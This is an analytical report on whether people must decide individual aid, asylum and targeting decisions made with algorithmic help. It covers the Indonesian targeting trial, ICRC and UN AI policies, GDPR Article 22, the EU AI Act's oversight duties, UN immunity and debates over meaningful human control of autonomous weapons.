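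But people also respond to things that should not matter. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) examined asylum decisions in the United States, including 133,000 by 884 asylum officers and 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. Colombian applicants in Miami's immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. In one regional office, some officers granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. An applicant's chances also varied with the quality of their lawyer and the judge's gender and previous job.

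Grant rates can't be used to tell which judge was right. But a clerk often assigned the cases at random, so differences between applicants are unlikely to explain such large gaps in grant rates between colleagues who each heard many cases. Sagun, Şirin and Chen found in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* that machine learning could predict the final outcome of US asylum cases early on. If so, the details that a human judge is supposed to notice may have made little difference in many of those cases.

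None of this shows that software would decide asylum claims well. A model trained on these decisions could reproduce the judges' habits, and applying the 5% judge's standard to everyone would be consistent but not fair. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more effective, independent appeals, and rejected quotas for grants. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, immigration-law scholar Stephen Legomsky responded that some inconsistency may have to be tolerated. Applicants assigned to stricter judges would bear the consequences.

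Huq also objects that adding a person can increase the total number of errors. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made federal sentencing guidelines advisory, which gave judges more discretion. Differences between judges then rose sharply, nearly doubling in some places, and some studies found that racial disparities grew as well. Appeals carry a similar risk, because the people who appeal are not always those the system has wronged. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?* gives the example of wealthy parents who challenge their children's low but correct grades and win.

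This could happen in aid. Suppose software refuses 1,000 families, 100 of them wrongly. Of the 300 that appeal, 60 were wrongly refused and 240 rightly. Reviewers approve 45 of the wrongly refused families, but also 60 of the rightly refused ones. They correct 45 errors and make 60 new ones, so the total rises from 100 to 115. An organisation might still accept this if it thought leaving out a hungry family was much worse than feeding one that could manage without aid. With a fixed budget, though, feeding the 60 extra families would leave less food for others.

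Huq would rather improve the system than add a reviewer to each case, and proposes a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision" that courts could enforce. Huq uses "well-calibrated" more broadly than statisticians do, to include fair procedure, privacy and equality. Statistical calibration alone would protect very little. If half the households in a district are poor, a model that gives every household a 0.5 probability of being poor is perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing between them.

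Huq's proposal fits aid less well than government. He wrote about decisions by states, and a family in a refugee camp can seldom take an aid agency to court. Checking a system also requires reliable information about the people it has assessed. In Togo, the researchers had to interview thousands of subscribers before they could estimate how many of the poorest the model missed. An organisation that skips such a survey may have no person examining the case and no evidence that the software works.

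Much of the case for a human decision depends on the kind of criterion staff apply. If a programme is for every household with a child under five, a reviewer can correct a wrong birth date but has little else to judge. "Greatest need", however, is an open standard that no list of facts can fully capture. Huq argues that even an open standard becomes a set of predictable rules once officials have applied it to hundreds or thousands of cases. That is plausible for a stable welfare office but less so in a new emergency, where last year's cases may be a poor guide, as the loss of accuracy from old phone data in Togo suggests.

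### Accuracy and acceptance in Indonesia

Whether human judgement improves a list of recipients depends partly on the list's purpose. Alatas and colleagues tested this with Indonesia's government in 640 neighbourhoods, averaging 54 households each. The programme made a single payment of about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage. The researchers randomly assigned each neighbourhood to one of three ways of choosing recipients. On average, the same share of households would receive money under each method.

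In 209 neighbourhoods, government surveyors recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its walls, roof and possessions, and a proxy means test turned them into a score. In another 214, residents met and ranked all households from richest to poorest. As they compared households, a facilitator placed cards with the households' names in order along a string. The remaining 217 used a hybrid method, in which residents ranked their neighbours first and the proxy means test then determined the final selection from the households near the bottom.

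A separate survey had already measured consumption in a sample of 5,753 households. The researchers counted an error when a household below about $2 per person a day, adjusted for local prices, received nothing, or when a household above that line was paid. The figures below for the community and hybrid methods are the formula's averages plus each method's estimated difference from the formula.

| Outcome | Formula | Community | Hybrid |
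|---|---|---|---|
| Households wrongly paid or left out | 30% | 33% | 33% |
| Poor households left out (exclusion error) | 52% | 54% | 53% |
| Non-poor households paid | 18% | 23% | 22% |
| Very poor households left out | 48% | 47% | 47% |
| Neighbourhood heads who called the method appropriate | 57% | 94% | 76% |
| Complaints in the comment box, per neighbourhood | 1.7 | 0.6 | 1.1 |

The formula was slightly more accurate, but the evidence for the overall difference is weak, and the differences in exclusion error could easily be due to chance. Residents' extra mistakes were mainly in choosing households somewhat above the poverty line. In simulations of larger payments, the choice of method made no statistically significant difference to poverty. The methods differed much more in how well people accepted them. Residents were more satisfied with the community's lists and wanted fewer changes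 to them, and staff had less trouble handing out the money.

Alatas and colleagues looked for favouritism and found none. Leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive money when residents chose than when the formula did. The residents seem instead to have understood poverty differently, as may also have happened in Bangladesh. They gave more weight to a household's ability to earn, and considered widowed people poorer than others with the same consumption. Their rankings also matched households' ratings of themselves more closely than the formula's did.

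The experiment also showed some limits of human attention. Ranking a neighbourhood took an average of 1.7 hours, and residents appear to have judged the first few households more accurately than those they reached in the second half of the meeting. The community method was still cheaper than the formula, at $65 per village compared with $146, or $110 compared with $153 after counting the value of residents' time. A human process can therefore cost less than a formula, although here the residents did much of the work for free.

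Taking part in the meetings did not explain people's satisfaction, since they were about equally satisfied whether meetings were open to everyone or admitted only a few local leaders. They may have valued knowing that a local process had taken place, or preferred the resulting list. The hybrid method, in which residents ranked their neighbours and a formula was then used to make the final selection, pleased neighbourhood heads. But in the follow-up survey, which covered only Central Java, households were no more satisfied with it than with the formula alone.

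This test compared neighbours with a simple formula, and little money was at stake, so it cannot show that people would prefer a caseworker to an AI system. The people affected can also play a larger part than either method allowed. *Targeting the poor*, a report by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues for the evaluation funder 3ie, describes a later trial in 600 Indonesian villages where officials let people put themselves forward. The recipients were poorer than those selected by a proxy means test, and the approach cost less to administer.

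### Relationship

Aid workers seldom know a community as its residents do, and building trust takes time and personal contact. Devidal writes that the ICRC's precautionary approach means avoiding AI where it makes it harder for the organisation to be physically present and deal with people directly. This matters partly because, in a war, what communities and armed groups think of an organisation affects whether its staff can reach people and how safe they are. In *Lost in digital translation?*, Devidal (2024) argues more broadly that competition and the wish to stay relevant too often drive humanitarian innovation, while the humanitarian principles become an afterthought.

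Empathy matters for its own sake as well. A mother who learns that a search has probably found her son's body needs somebody with her, even if a machine could word the message perfectly. Personal contact also brings out information that a form would miss. For example, a woman may mention a violent relative only on a caseworker's third visit.

A slow human process leaves people without help. Annan, whose organisation runs the Signpost information service, calls the scale of unmet need the moral case for AI. Signpost has reached 20 million people, but only about 591,000 of them, or 3%, received one-to-one guidance from a moderator. If the service had required a personal conversation for everyone, it would probably have reached far fewer people.

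Human review can cause long delays in aid selection too. At ten minutes each, reviewing 9,000 households would take 1,500 hours, or about nine months of one person's full-time work. Speed matters less when supplies are the main limit. If there is food for only 6,000 households, a faster ranking gets it to them sooner but does not feed the other 3,000, unless the organisation spends the saved wages on more food.

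Empathy can also conflict with impartiality. A caseworker who visits one family every week may find it hard to put a stranger's family first, even when that family's need is greater. Presence and trust are good reasons to keep aid workers in contact with the people they help, but an organisation can do that without letting the same workers decide who gets aid. A family might speak more freely to a visitor who has no say over its rations, because it would have less reason to hide livestock or exaggerate an illness.

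### Which decisions need a person every time?

To satisfy the responsibility argument, it is enough for a named official to be responsible for the system, provided that the official knows its error rates, can change or stop it, and can have individual cases reopened. The argument does not require a reviewer for every case, which is a separate safeguard. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, describes human oversight as a centrepiece of efforts around the world to regulate such systems, and criticises the policies that require it. Requiring a reviewer may even weaken responsibility where it matters most, if managers can blame the reviewer for a system that they chose.

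According to the relationship argument, a person should handle certain encounters, such as giving a family news of a missing relative or listening to a survivor of violence. This does not imply that the same person must also make the decision.

The argument from judgement supports having a person examine each case when the criterion is open to interpretation and the decisive facts are unlikely to be in the data. This applies to decisions about refugee status and protection referrals, but not to checking whether a household has a child under five. The argument also depends on results, because it gives no reason to involve human reviewers if they fail to catch the AI's mistakes or add more serious ones. It therefore cannot support a principle that is meant to hold however advanced AI becomes.

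Dignity could support such a principle because it does not depend on who makes fewer errors, but it is also the most disputed of the four. It applies most clearly when someone must weigh one person's need against another's, or take away support that a family relies on. Automating approvals and having people review only refusals works when there is enough for everyone who qualifies, because paying a household that meets a fixed criterion seems to wrong nobody. When there is not enough, each approval takes a place that another household might have had, and a person who reviews only refusals can help a refused household only by taking a place back from an approved one or finding more money.

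## Which rules require a human decision, and whom do they bind?

A family can insist that a person look at its case only if a rule obliges the organisation to have someone do so. Many texts on AI call for human oversight, but few require a person to decide each case. Aid organisations themselves make the broadest promises, and they also judge whether they have kept them. European law gives people rights they can enforce in court, but it covers only part of the aid sector, and UN agencies and the ICRC are largely immune from legal proceedings.

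### The ICRC's AI policy

The ICRC's 2024 policy, *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*, covers all its staff and its partnerships. It does not cover warring parties' use of AI, which international humanitarian law governs. According to the policy's official Persian translation, *ایجاد رویکردی بشردوستانه و مسئولانه*, the ICRC will ensure that people oversee AI systems and verify their outputs throughout the systems' life. Where AI supports decisions that could harm affected people, the ICRC also promises extra checks on the data and effective human oversight of the models, inputs and outputs.

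A team can verify a system's outputs without deciding each case. For example, it could check 200 of the system's 9,000 scores, find few mistakes and report that the system works well, even though nobody has considered the other 8,800 households.

Under the policy, accountability for decisions made with AI support "always" rests with the ICRC, the staff who use the tool, or both. In Wuzhen, Staehelin applied "always" to control instead. The difference matters when a caseworker approves a ranking without opening any of the files, because the policy holds the caseworker accountable for a result they hardly controlled.

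The ICRC also lists systems it will not use or supply to others, including those that manipulate people, exploit weaknesses linked to age, disability or poverty, or build face databases by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or security cameras. It also refuses emotion recognition, except for medical or safety reasons. The list closely follows the practices banned by Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which is one of the policy's stated sources. The list does not include fully automated decisions about aid. Staehelin went further in Wuzhen when he spoke of "firmly rejecting uses that undermine human control".

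The ICRC's refusal of systems that rely on social scoring could cause trouble if staff took it literally. The ICRC defines social scoring as evaluating or classifying people by their social behaviour or personal characteristics. The EU bans such scoring only when it leads to treatment that is unjustified, disproportionate or unrelated to the context the data came from. The ICRC's definition has no such condition, so it seems to cover any model like Togo's, which ranked people by how they used their phones. The ICRC probably did not intend this, because elsewhere in the policy it commits to using AI to identify and prioritise needs. The policy does not specify how ranking by need differs from social scoring.

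The ICRC enforces its AI policy internally, and Devidal writes that its Digital Governance Board will oversee compliance. The ICRC calls its guidance aspirational and makes implementation depend on its operational and financial capacity. According to the English preface in The Living Library's *Building a Responsible Humanitarian Approach*, the policy is "meant to help ICRC staff learn about AI". It still has some force inside the organisation, since the ICRC undertakes to reject or stop using any system whose risks it cannot adequately reduce.

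The ICRC's separate rules on personal data are stricter. They bind the organisation, and people can complain about breaches to its Data Protection Commission through its Data Protection Office. A man whose medical details ended up in an unauthorised chatbot could therefore complain formally. If he objected instead that no person had considered his case, he would have to rely more on the AI policy, which also promises complaint and redress mechanisms, but only as aspirational guidance.

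Staff may also use AI that nobody has assessed. Access Now's *Reinventing humanitarian aid procurement for the age of AI* (2026) reports that algorithmic systems enter aid work "mostly by the backdoor, often without safeguards". Suppliers also sometimes add AI to a product after the ICRC has approved it. Under the ICRC's policy, a fundamental change, such as replacing text-matching with AI to choose search results, may call for a new assessment.

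The policy does not bind the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies, which are separate organisations. In December 2025 the Red Cross and Red Crescent Movement (2025) prepared draft elements for a resolution on technology. The draft presents earlier work, including the ICRC's data protection handbook, as a framework that ties innovation and safeguards to the Movement's values.

### What the UN has promised

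UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021. The recommendation accepts that people may choose to rely on AI in limited contexts because it works better, but says that AI can never replace ultimate human responsibility. It also says that people should not, as a rule, cede life-and-death decisions to AI, and that a person should make the final decision when its effects would be irreversible or hard to reverse.

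Some aid decisions clearly meet this description. If staff send a patient to the back of the queue in a field hospital, nobody may be able to undo the result. Removing a family from a food list is harder to classify, because staff can restore the ration a month later, but a malnourished child may not recover. The UNESCO recommendation is addressed to governments and does not legally bind them, though UNESCO asks them to report on what they have done to follow it.

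UN organisations have their own rules in the *Principles for the Ethical Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which the UN System Chief Executives Board issued in 2022. The ten principles draw on UNESCO's text, but the one on human autonomy and oversight is broader than UNESCO's rule because it covers decisions that affect fundamental human rights as well as matters of life and death. As a rule, UN organisations must not cede either kind of decision to AI, and people must be able to override a system. This principle comes close to Staehelin's statement but allows exceptions, because it says "as a rule" instead of "always". The board, which brings together the heads of UN organisations to coordinate their work, leaves each organisation to apply the principles itself and cannot punish one that fails to.

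In its approach to AI, UNHCR (2025) promises to keep a "human-in-command" at all stages. An expert group advising the European Commission popularised this term in 2019. The term means that people can oversee a system's overall activity and effects, and can decide when and how to use it. This is a weaker requirement than keeping a human in the loop. A director who approved a model and reviewed its error rates quarterly could be in command of it even if nobody read individual files.

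UNHCR is more specific about refugee status. It is developing a tool to find out why cases stall between interview, transcription, assessment and review, so that managers can, for example, assign interpreters where they are short. The agency says the tool "is not aimed at automating eligibility decisions". This limit protects the eligibility decision, but a manager who used the tool to reorder cases could still affect how long a refugee waits for one.

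The commitment is vaguer for registration. UNHCR interviews and registers about 100,000 refugees a month, and it uses AI to look for irregularities in their data, partly to detect people who misrepresent their needs. The agency says that a similar tool for financial data flags irregularities "for review", but it doesn't say this about the tool for refugees' data. Staff may well review both, since the general commitment to a human in command covers both, but a refugee whose data is flagged cannot cite a specific promise of review.

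Within UNHCR, a Transformation Governance Board oversees digital projects, an Architecture Review Board checks whether AI products meet its technical standards, and managers must review operational risks. UNHCR also wants refugees to help design its AI systems, but this does not give them the power to stop one. UNHCR (2026) reaffirmed "sustained human oversight" in July, and its web page, UNHCR's *AI Approach*, promises AI use "always with human oversight". UNHCR applies "always" to oversight, while the ICRC's policy applies it to accountability and only Staehelin applies it to control of the decision.

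Outsiders know less about the rules at the World Food Programme (WFP). Its Global AI Strategy for 2025 to 2027 names governance and ethics as one of five areas of work. More detailed rules may be in its interim AI guidance of 2025, but a WFP note on AI in evaluations marks that document "internal only", so families cannot read the guidance or rely on it, even if it is strict.

OCHA belongs to the UN Secretariat, so the 2022 principles apply to it too. Its Data Responsibility Guidelines deal mainly with how organisations collect, share and protect information. They are less relevant to human control over individual decisions, partly because OCHA seldom decides which household receives aid.

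### Article 22 and the right to a human

Since 2018, Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people an enforceable right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data, if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. Losing cash that pays for a family's food would very probably count as significant.

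The article has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still give their own view, contest the result and demand that a human intervene. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnicity or religion.

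Consent is a poor basis for automating aid. Tech Policy Press' *Uncovering the Humanitarian and Nonprofit Sectors' AI Governance Crisis* argues that someone who must agree in order to receive life-saving help has no genuine choice and so cannot validly consent. The contract exception is little better, because a gift of food does not usually involve a contract that requires automation. The remaining exception, authorisation by law, is useful mainly to governments. If Togo's programme had run in an EU country, Article 22 would probably have applied, because no person considered an applicant between registration and payment. The government could still have passed a law allowing these fully automated decisions.

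The word "solely" is the article's main weakness, because the right may not apply if a person takes part in the decision. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent organisations from adding a token reviewer. Their guidance requires the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision, and to consider all the relevant data. The EU's highest court also held in its 2023 SCHUFA judgment that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

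People can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. Authorities can fine an organisation up to €20 million or, for a business, up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The GDPR applies when an organisation processes data as part of the activities of an office in the EU, even if the people concerned live elsewhere. A charity run from Paris that automatically selects families in Chad can therefore fall under Article 22, but a charity doing the same with no European office does not.

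The rule is stricter in some parts of Europe than in others, and it may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which organisations may fully automate a decision. The United Kingdom had already loosened its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations there may now make most decisions without meaningful human involvement, provided they inform people and let them obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data.

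This affects asylum because governments hope that AI will relieve overburdened administrations. Open Rights Group's *Legal Opinion on the use of AI tools in the asylum process* (2026) explains how British civil society groups can assess the government's AI tools in talks with officials or in court. An organisation can't challenge a tool until it learns that officials use it, so Article 22 and its British successor most help people who already know how a decision was made.

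### The AI Act's oversight duties

Unlike Article 22, which focuses on the person affected by a decision, the AI Act regulates the system. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, most of which Annex III lists by purpose. Under its Article 14, the company or body that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 expressly mentions automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily.

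Under Article 26, an organisation that uses a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties are more exact than anything in the humanitarian policies, but they do not generally require a person to decide each case. A welfare office could let software make routine decisions as long as trained staff monitored it and could step in, although Article 22 might then give an applicant a claim of their own.

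The Act comes closest to requiring a human decision when software identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must then separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the double check would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

Canada has stricter rules for its own officials. Its federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making ranks systems by their likely impact on people, and a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels. The immigration department has since promised to avoid autonomous AI systems that can refuse applications, according to Digital Watch's *Canada’s IRCC sets AI strategy for immigration services*. That promise is departmental strategy, not statute, but it does cover the decision itself.

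#### Benefits, triage and asylum

Several of the uses listed in Annex III resemble aid work. The clause on benefits covers systems that public authorities, or others acting on their behalf, use to judge eligibility for essential public assistance or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim it. Another clause covers emergency patient triage and is not limited to public authorities, so a private charity's hospital in the EU could fall under it.

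The Act classifies as high-risk any system that helps the competent authorities to examine asylum applications, including when they assess whether evidence is reliable. Other clauses cover lie detectors and tools that estimate the risk a migrant poses. EuroMeSCo's *The use of AI tools in asylum procedures* (2025) reports that EU countries use AI for tasks such as recognising languages and dialects, registering applicants and searching texts. If dialect software contradicts an applicant's account of where she comes from, it may damage her credibility. Software that officials use to check such accounts seems to fall under the clause on evidence.

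It is harder to tell whether the oversight duties apply to summaries of country conditions. Article 6 exempts a system listed in Annex III if it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and does not materially influence the decision. Systems that profile individuals never qualify. ACCORD's AI-drafted summaries do not profile anyone and look preparatory, but an omission could still influence the outcome if officials relied on the summary alone. The answer may therefore depend on whether a regulator considers the software's intended task or how officials actually use the summaries.

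None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The Act entered into force in August 2024, and the duties were originally due to apply in August 2026. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that the EU published amendments on 24 July 2026, which took effect three days later. The new date for systems on the Annex III list is 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, a summary by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, stresses that the risk-based approach has not changed. Once the duties apply, national authorities will be able to fine companies up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaches. Each country decides how far it will fine its own public bodies.

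### Who stays out of reach

Two families could receive the same score from the same software and have very different rights, depending largely on who is paying. The examples below assume that software alone selects the recipients and that the AI Act's duties have begun to apply.

| Who selects the recipients | Does Article 22 of the GDPR apply? | Does the AI Act's benefits clause apply? | Who outside the organisation can enforce EU rules? |
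|---|---|---|---|
| A Greek ministry paying public benefits | Yes | Yes | Greek regulators and courts |
| A charity selecting people on the ministry's behalf | Yes | Yes | Greek regulators and courts |
| A charity run from Paris, giving away its own donations in Chad | Yes | No | French regulators and courts |
| UNHCR, paying refugees in Greece | Immunity prevents enforcement | Only if it acts for the government, and immunity prevents enforcement | Nobody, unless the UN waives immunity |
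| Togo's government, paying its own citizens | No | No | Nobody |

The benefits clause does not cover the Paris charity because it is neither a public authority nor acting for one. Lawmakers wrote the clause with welfare offices in mind, and families in Europe usually depend on the state for essential help. People in a war or a refugee camp may depend just as heavily on a charity or a UN agency. Togo's citizens would have to rely on Togolese law.

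UNHCR's position has a different legal basis. The 1946 Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations gives the UN immunity from every form of legal process unless the UN expressly waives it. This immunity covers UNHCR, the World Food Programme and OCHA, and host governments may not search UN premises or archives. The AI Act exempts international organisations only for certain cooperation on law enforcement and justice. But even if one of the Act's duties applied to a UN agency, a national regulator could not fine the agency or demand its files.

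The same convention obliges the UN to provide suitable ways of settling private-law disputes, but this obligation can do little to help victims. After peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, nearly 10,000 people died, and the UN refused to consider victims' claims for compensation. Some victims sued in New York, but in 2016 a US appeals court upheld the UN's immunity even though the UN had offered them no way to settle their claims. A household that an algorithm had left off a food aid list would have a much weaker case than the cholera victims had.

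The ICRC is a private association under Swiss law, not part of the UN, and its tasks include those that states gave it in the Geneva Conventions. Switzerland granted it immunity from legal process, with some exceptions, in a 1993 agreement. Many countries where it works have made similar agreements, so the extent of its protection varies by country.

Without immunity, a government at war with part of its own population could use a data protection inspection to obtain the names and addresses of people the ICRC had visited. If armed groups expected this, they might refuse to let ICRC staff in. But immunity also makes the organisations with the most sensitive records the hardest to hold to account. According to Tech Policy Press, UNHCR has registered more than 19 million people, with 15.8 million photographs of faces, and the World Food Programme holds records on over 31 million people in 59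 countries.

Companies that supply AI have no such immunity. Access Now warns that aid organisations risk becoming "mediators of trust between affected communities and tech companies". That role gives them some bargaining power. A UN agency could write the requirements of Article 14 into its contracts, or require suppliers to follow a voluntary framework such as SAFE AI. Donors could attach the same conditions to their funding. The agency could then reject a system if staff could not question or override its scores. But the contract would normally give a wrongly excluded family no claim against the agency or the supplier.

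## What does meaningful human control mean in war?

"Meaningful human control" is the best-known phrase from the talks on autonomous weapons, where diplomats have argued for more than a decade over what counts as human control. Much of the vocabulary of human control comes from those talks. Roughly, a person has meaningful control when they have the information, time, competence and authority to shape the outcome. Governments disagree about how much of each a person needs and when, and about whether a weapon that falls short should be illegal. An aid agency would face a similar problem if it made a supplier promise that "staff can override the software", because it would still have to work out what counts as a real override.

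### How the phrase began

By 2013 British ministers had said that the country's weapons would always be under human control. The campaign group Article 36 wanted to know what that meant, and in *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) it called for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* (2016), written for Article 36, Heather Roff and Richard Moyes note that almost everyone rejects a machine that uses force with no human control. They argue that a person who presses "fire" whenever a computer signals, without understanding the situation, is not meaningfully in control either. They conclude that control requires predictable, reliable and transparent technology, accurate information about the weapon and its surroundings, a chance to act in time, and someone who is accountable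 afterwards.

The words "individual attack" also matter because, if a commander could treat a month of strikes across a province as one attack, a single signature at the start would nominally put all of them under human control.

States took up the subject in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Experts met informally from 2014 to 2016, when the treaty's members set up a formal group of governmental experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The group met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to draft elements of a possible agreement. The group works by consensus, so any member can block proposed wording.

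The group's drafts used "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead of the campaigners' phrase, "meaningful human control". Article 36 (2024) treated a similar Geneva wording as equivalent to its own, and Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) put the substance of the requirement above the choice of term. Both organisations cared less about the wording than about getting an agreement that prohibits weapons without such control.

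### What the ICRC wants to ban, and what it would limit

Since 2021 the ICRC has called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons. Its April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* proposes two prohibitions and limits on the remaining autonomous weapons.

One prohibition covers unpredictable weapons, those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain what they do. International humanitarian law, the law of war, requires a commander to direct an attack at a specific military objective and to limit the attack's effects. A commander can't do either without a fair idea of what the weapon will hit. Machine learning makes this harder, since even engineers may not be able to explain why a trained system picked out one truck and ignored another. A system that keeps learning after launch may also behave differently from the one the army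 tested.

The other prohibition covers weapons designed or used to target people directly. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight, and a weapon would have to recognise them in battle. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which these weapons would not carry a significant risk of unlawful killing. It also warns that they could spread to police forces, which may use lethal force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals.

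The ICRC's second proposed ban covers weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", which closely follows the definition in the 1997 treaty against landmines. Because the ban depends on what triggers the weapon, one that homes in on tanks could remain legal even though it would kill the crew.

For weapons that fall under neither ban, the ICRC wants a combination of limits:

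- **Targets.** The weapon may attack only things that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning can be a lawful target then, but a weapon that strikes it in the afternoon may kill ordinary passengers.
- **Duration and area.** The longer a weapon operates and the more ground it covers, the less its user can know about what it will meet.
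- **Scale.** A cap on the number of strikes limits the damage if the user has misjudged the situation.
- **Situation.** The weapon may operate only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- **Supervision.** As far as feasible, a person must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off. Where that is not feasible, the weapon needs a mechanism to destroy or disable itself.

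Most of these limits take effect before launch. Only supervision requires someone to watch during the attack, and it is the only limit the ICRC qualifies with "to the maximum extent feasible". The ICRC therefore accepts that a person may sometimes exercise control mainly by deciding where, when and against what to release a weapon.

The limits would remove much of what makes these weapons attractive to armies. A force whose radio links are jammed wants a weapon that can search a wide area alone, and a rule against using it near civilians would rule out its use in most urban fighting. Russia argued in Geneva that autonomous weapons could reduce harm and that existing law covers them. In August 2026, ICRC President Mirjana Spoljaric and UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned that the world was close to a "moral red line", the targeting of humans by machines, according to The Brussels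 Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026). They had first appealed to governments together in 2023 and set 2026 as the deadline for rules.

### Tracking and tracing

If a commander can exercise control before launch, we need a way to tell whether that control lasts until the weapon strikes. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person controls an action when the process that produces it responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these ideas into two conditions for machines.

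*Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. One test is whether the system would behave differently if the reasons for its action changed. *Tracing* requires at least one person involved in the system's design or use to understand both what it can do and that others may fairly hold them responsible for its effects.

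Suppose a commander needs to destroy enemy air-defence radars before her own aircraft cross a valley. She launches a drone that circles for up to two hours over an area of ten kilometres by ten. It dives on any source of radar signals that matches a profile in its memory, without anyone approving the dive.

Her reasons are to remove a threat to the aircraft and to spare civilians. If the enemy crew switches the radar off for good, the drone does not attack, which fits the first reason well enough. If the crew instead parks the radar beside a clinic and keeps it on, the commander has a strong reason to hold back, but the drone senses only radar signals, so it dives anyway. Its behaviour no longer tracks her reasons. She could fix this without changing the software, for example by sending the drone only over ground that her staff had surveyed an hour earlier and limiting the flight to fifteen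 minutes. Tracking can therefore depend on the whole arrangement of people, procedures and machine.

To test tracing, suppose the manufacturer sent out an update last week that widened the stored profile so that it also matches the weather radar at a civilian airport. The engineers know about the profile but not where the drone will fly, and the commander knows about the airport but not about the update. If the drone hits the radar and kills a technician, many people will have contributed, but none of them understood enough to be fairly held responsible for the death. Tracing would have required someone, perhaps the officer who cleared the updated drone for use in that region, to know both facts and accept responsibility for using it there.

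A weapon can meet the tracing condition and fail the tracking condition. A commander who knows that a drone cannot detect clinics, and launches it over a town anyway, is plainly answerable for what follows, but that does not protect the patients. Tracking also requires more than obedience. A drone that perfectly carried out an order to bomb a market would respond to its user's wishes but not to the moral reasons against the attack.

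On this account, a person can have control without watching a screen or pressing a button. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* reports that the chair asked governments in Geneva whether people may exercise control "in a more indirect manner", for instance before a system selects its target. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would allow this if both conditions held.

Their account does not specify how sensitive to reasons a weapon must be. No weapon responds to all of them. An artillery shell cannot turn back if a child runs into the road, yet few people conclude that the gunner lacked control. But the shell is in the air for perhaps a minute, so the facts have little time to change. They have much more time to change while a drone searches for two hours, which is a good reason to treat the ICRC's limits on duration and area as part of control itself.

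### Rival wordings

The US Department of Defense had a formula before Article 36 did. Its Directive 3000.09, issued in November 2012 and revised in 2023, requires autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not ban any type of weapon outright, but senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before armed forces use them.

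"Judgment over the use of force" is a looser requirement than control over an attack. The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, explains in its *Defense Primer* on the policy that it means broader involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, rather than manual control of it. An officer who decides to switch on an automatic gun at the edge of a base has exercised judgment over the use of force, even if nobody approves each shot. US officials defend the word "appropriate" because the right level of involvement differs between weapons and situations. Roff and Moyes preferred "meaningful" partly because it states a general principle that does not vary with context.

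The Geneva drafts combined both ideas, and governments then argued over the details. The November 2024 version included a ban on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The *Rolling text* of 18 December 2025, from the group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), did not include that ban. It called such control "needed" to comply with international law and listed measures that states "should" take, including a responsible chain of command, limits on the types of target, duration, area and number of strikes, and a way to deactivate the weapon in time. The system was also not to change its mission significantly without human intervention.

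In January 2026, Human Rights Watch objected that the expert group had deleted a requirement for weapons' effects to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable to their users. A similar requirement was back in the draft by August, and the ICRC urged states to keep it. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on the night of 4 September, after Russia, the United States and some other states had insisted on changes. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) found that all four terms were gone. The final report also lost its references to design and development and to ethical considerations, and it covers only humanitarian law instead of international law as a whole. The ICRC's August requests for a ban on targeting people and a limit to objectives that are military by nature are not among the gains that Human Rights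 Watch lists.

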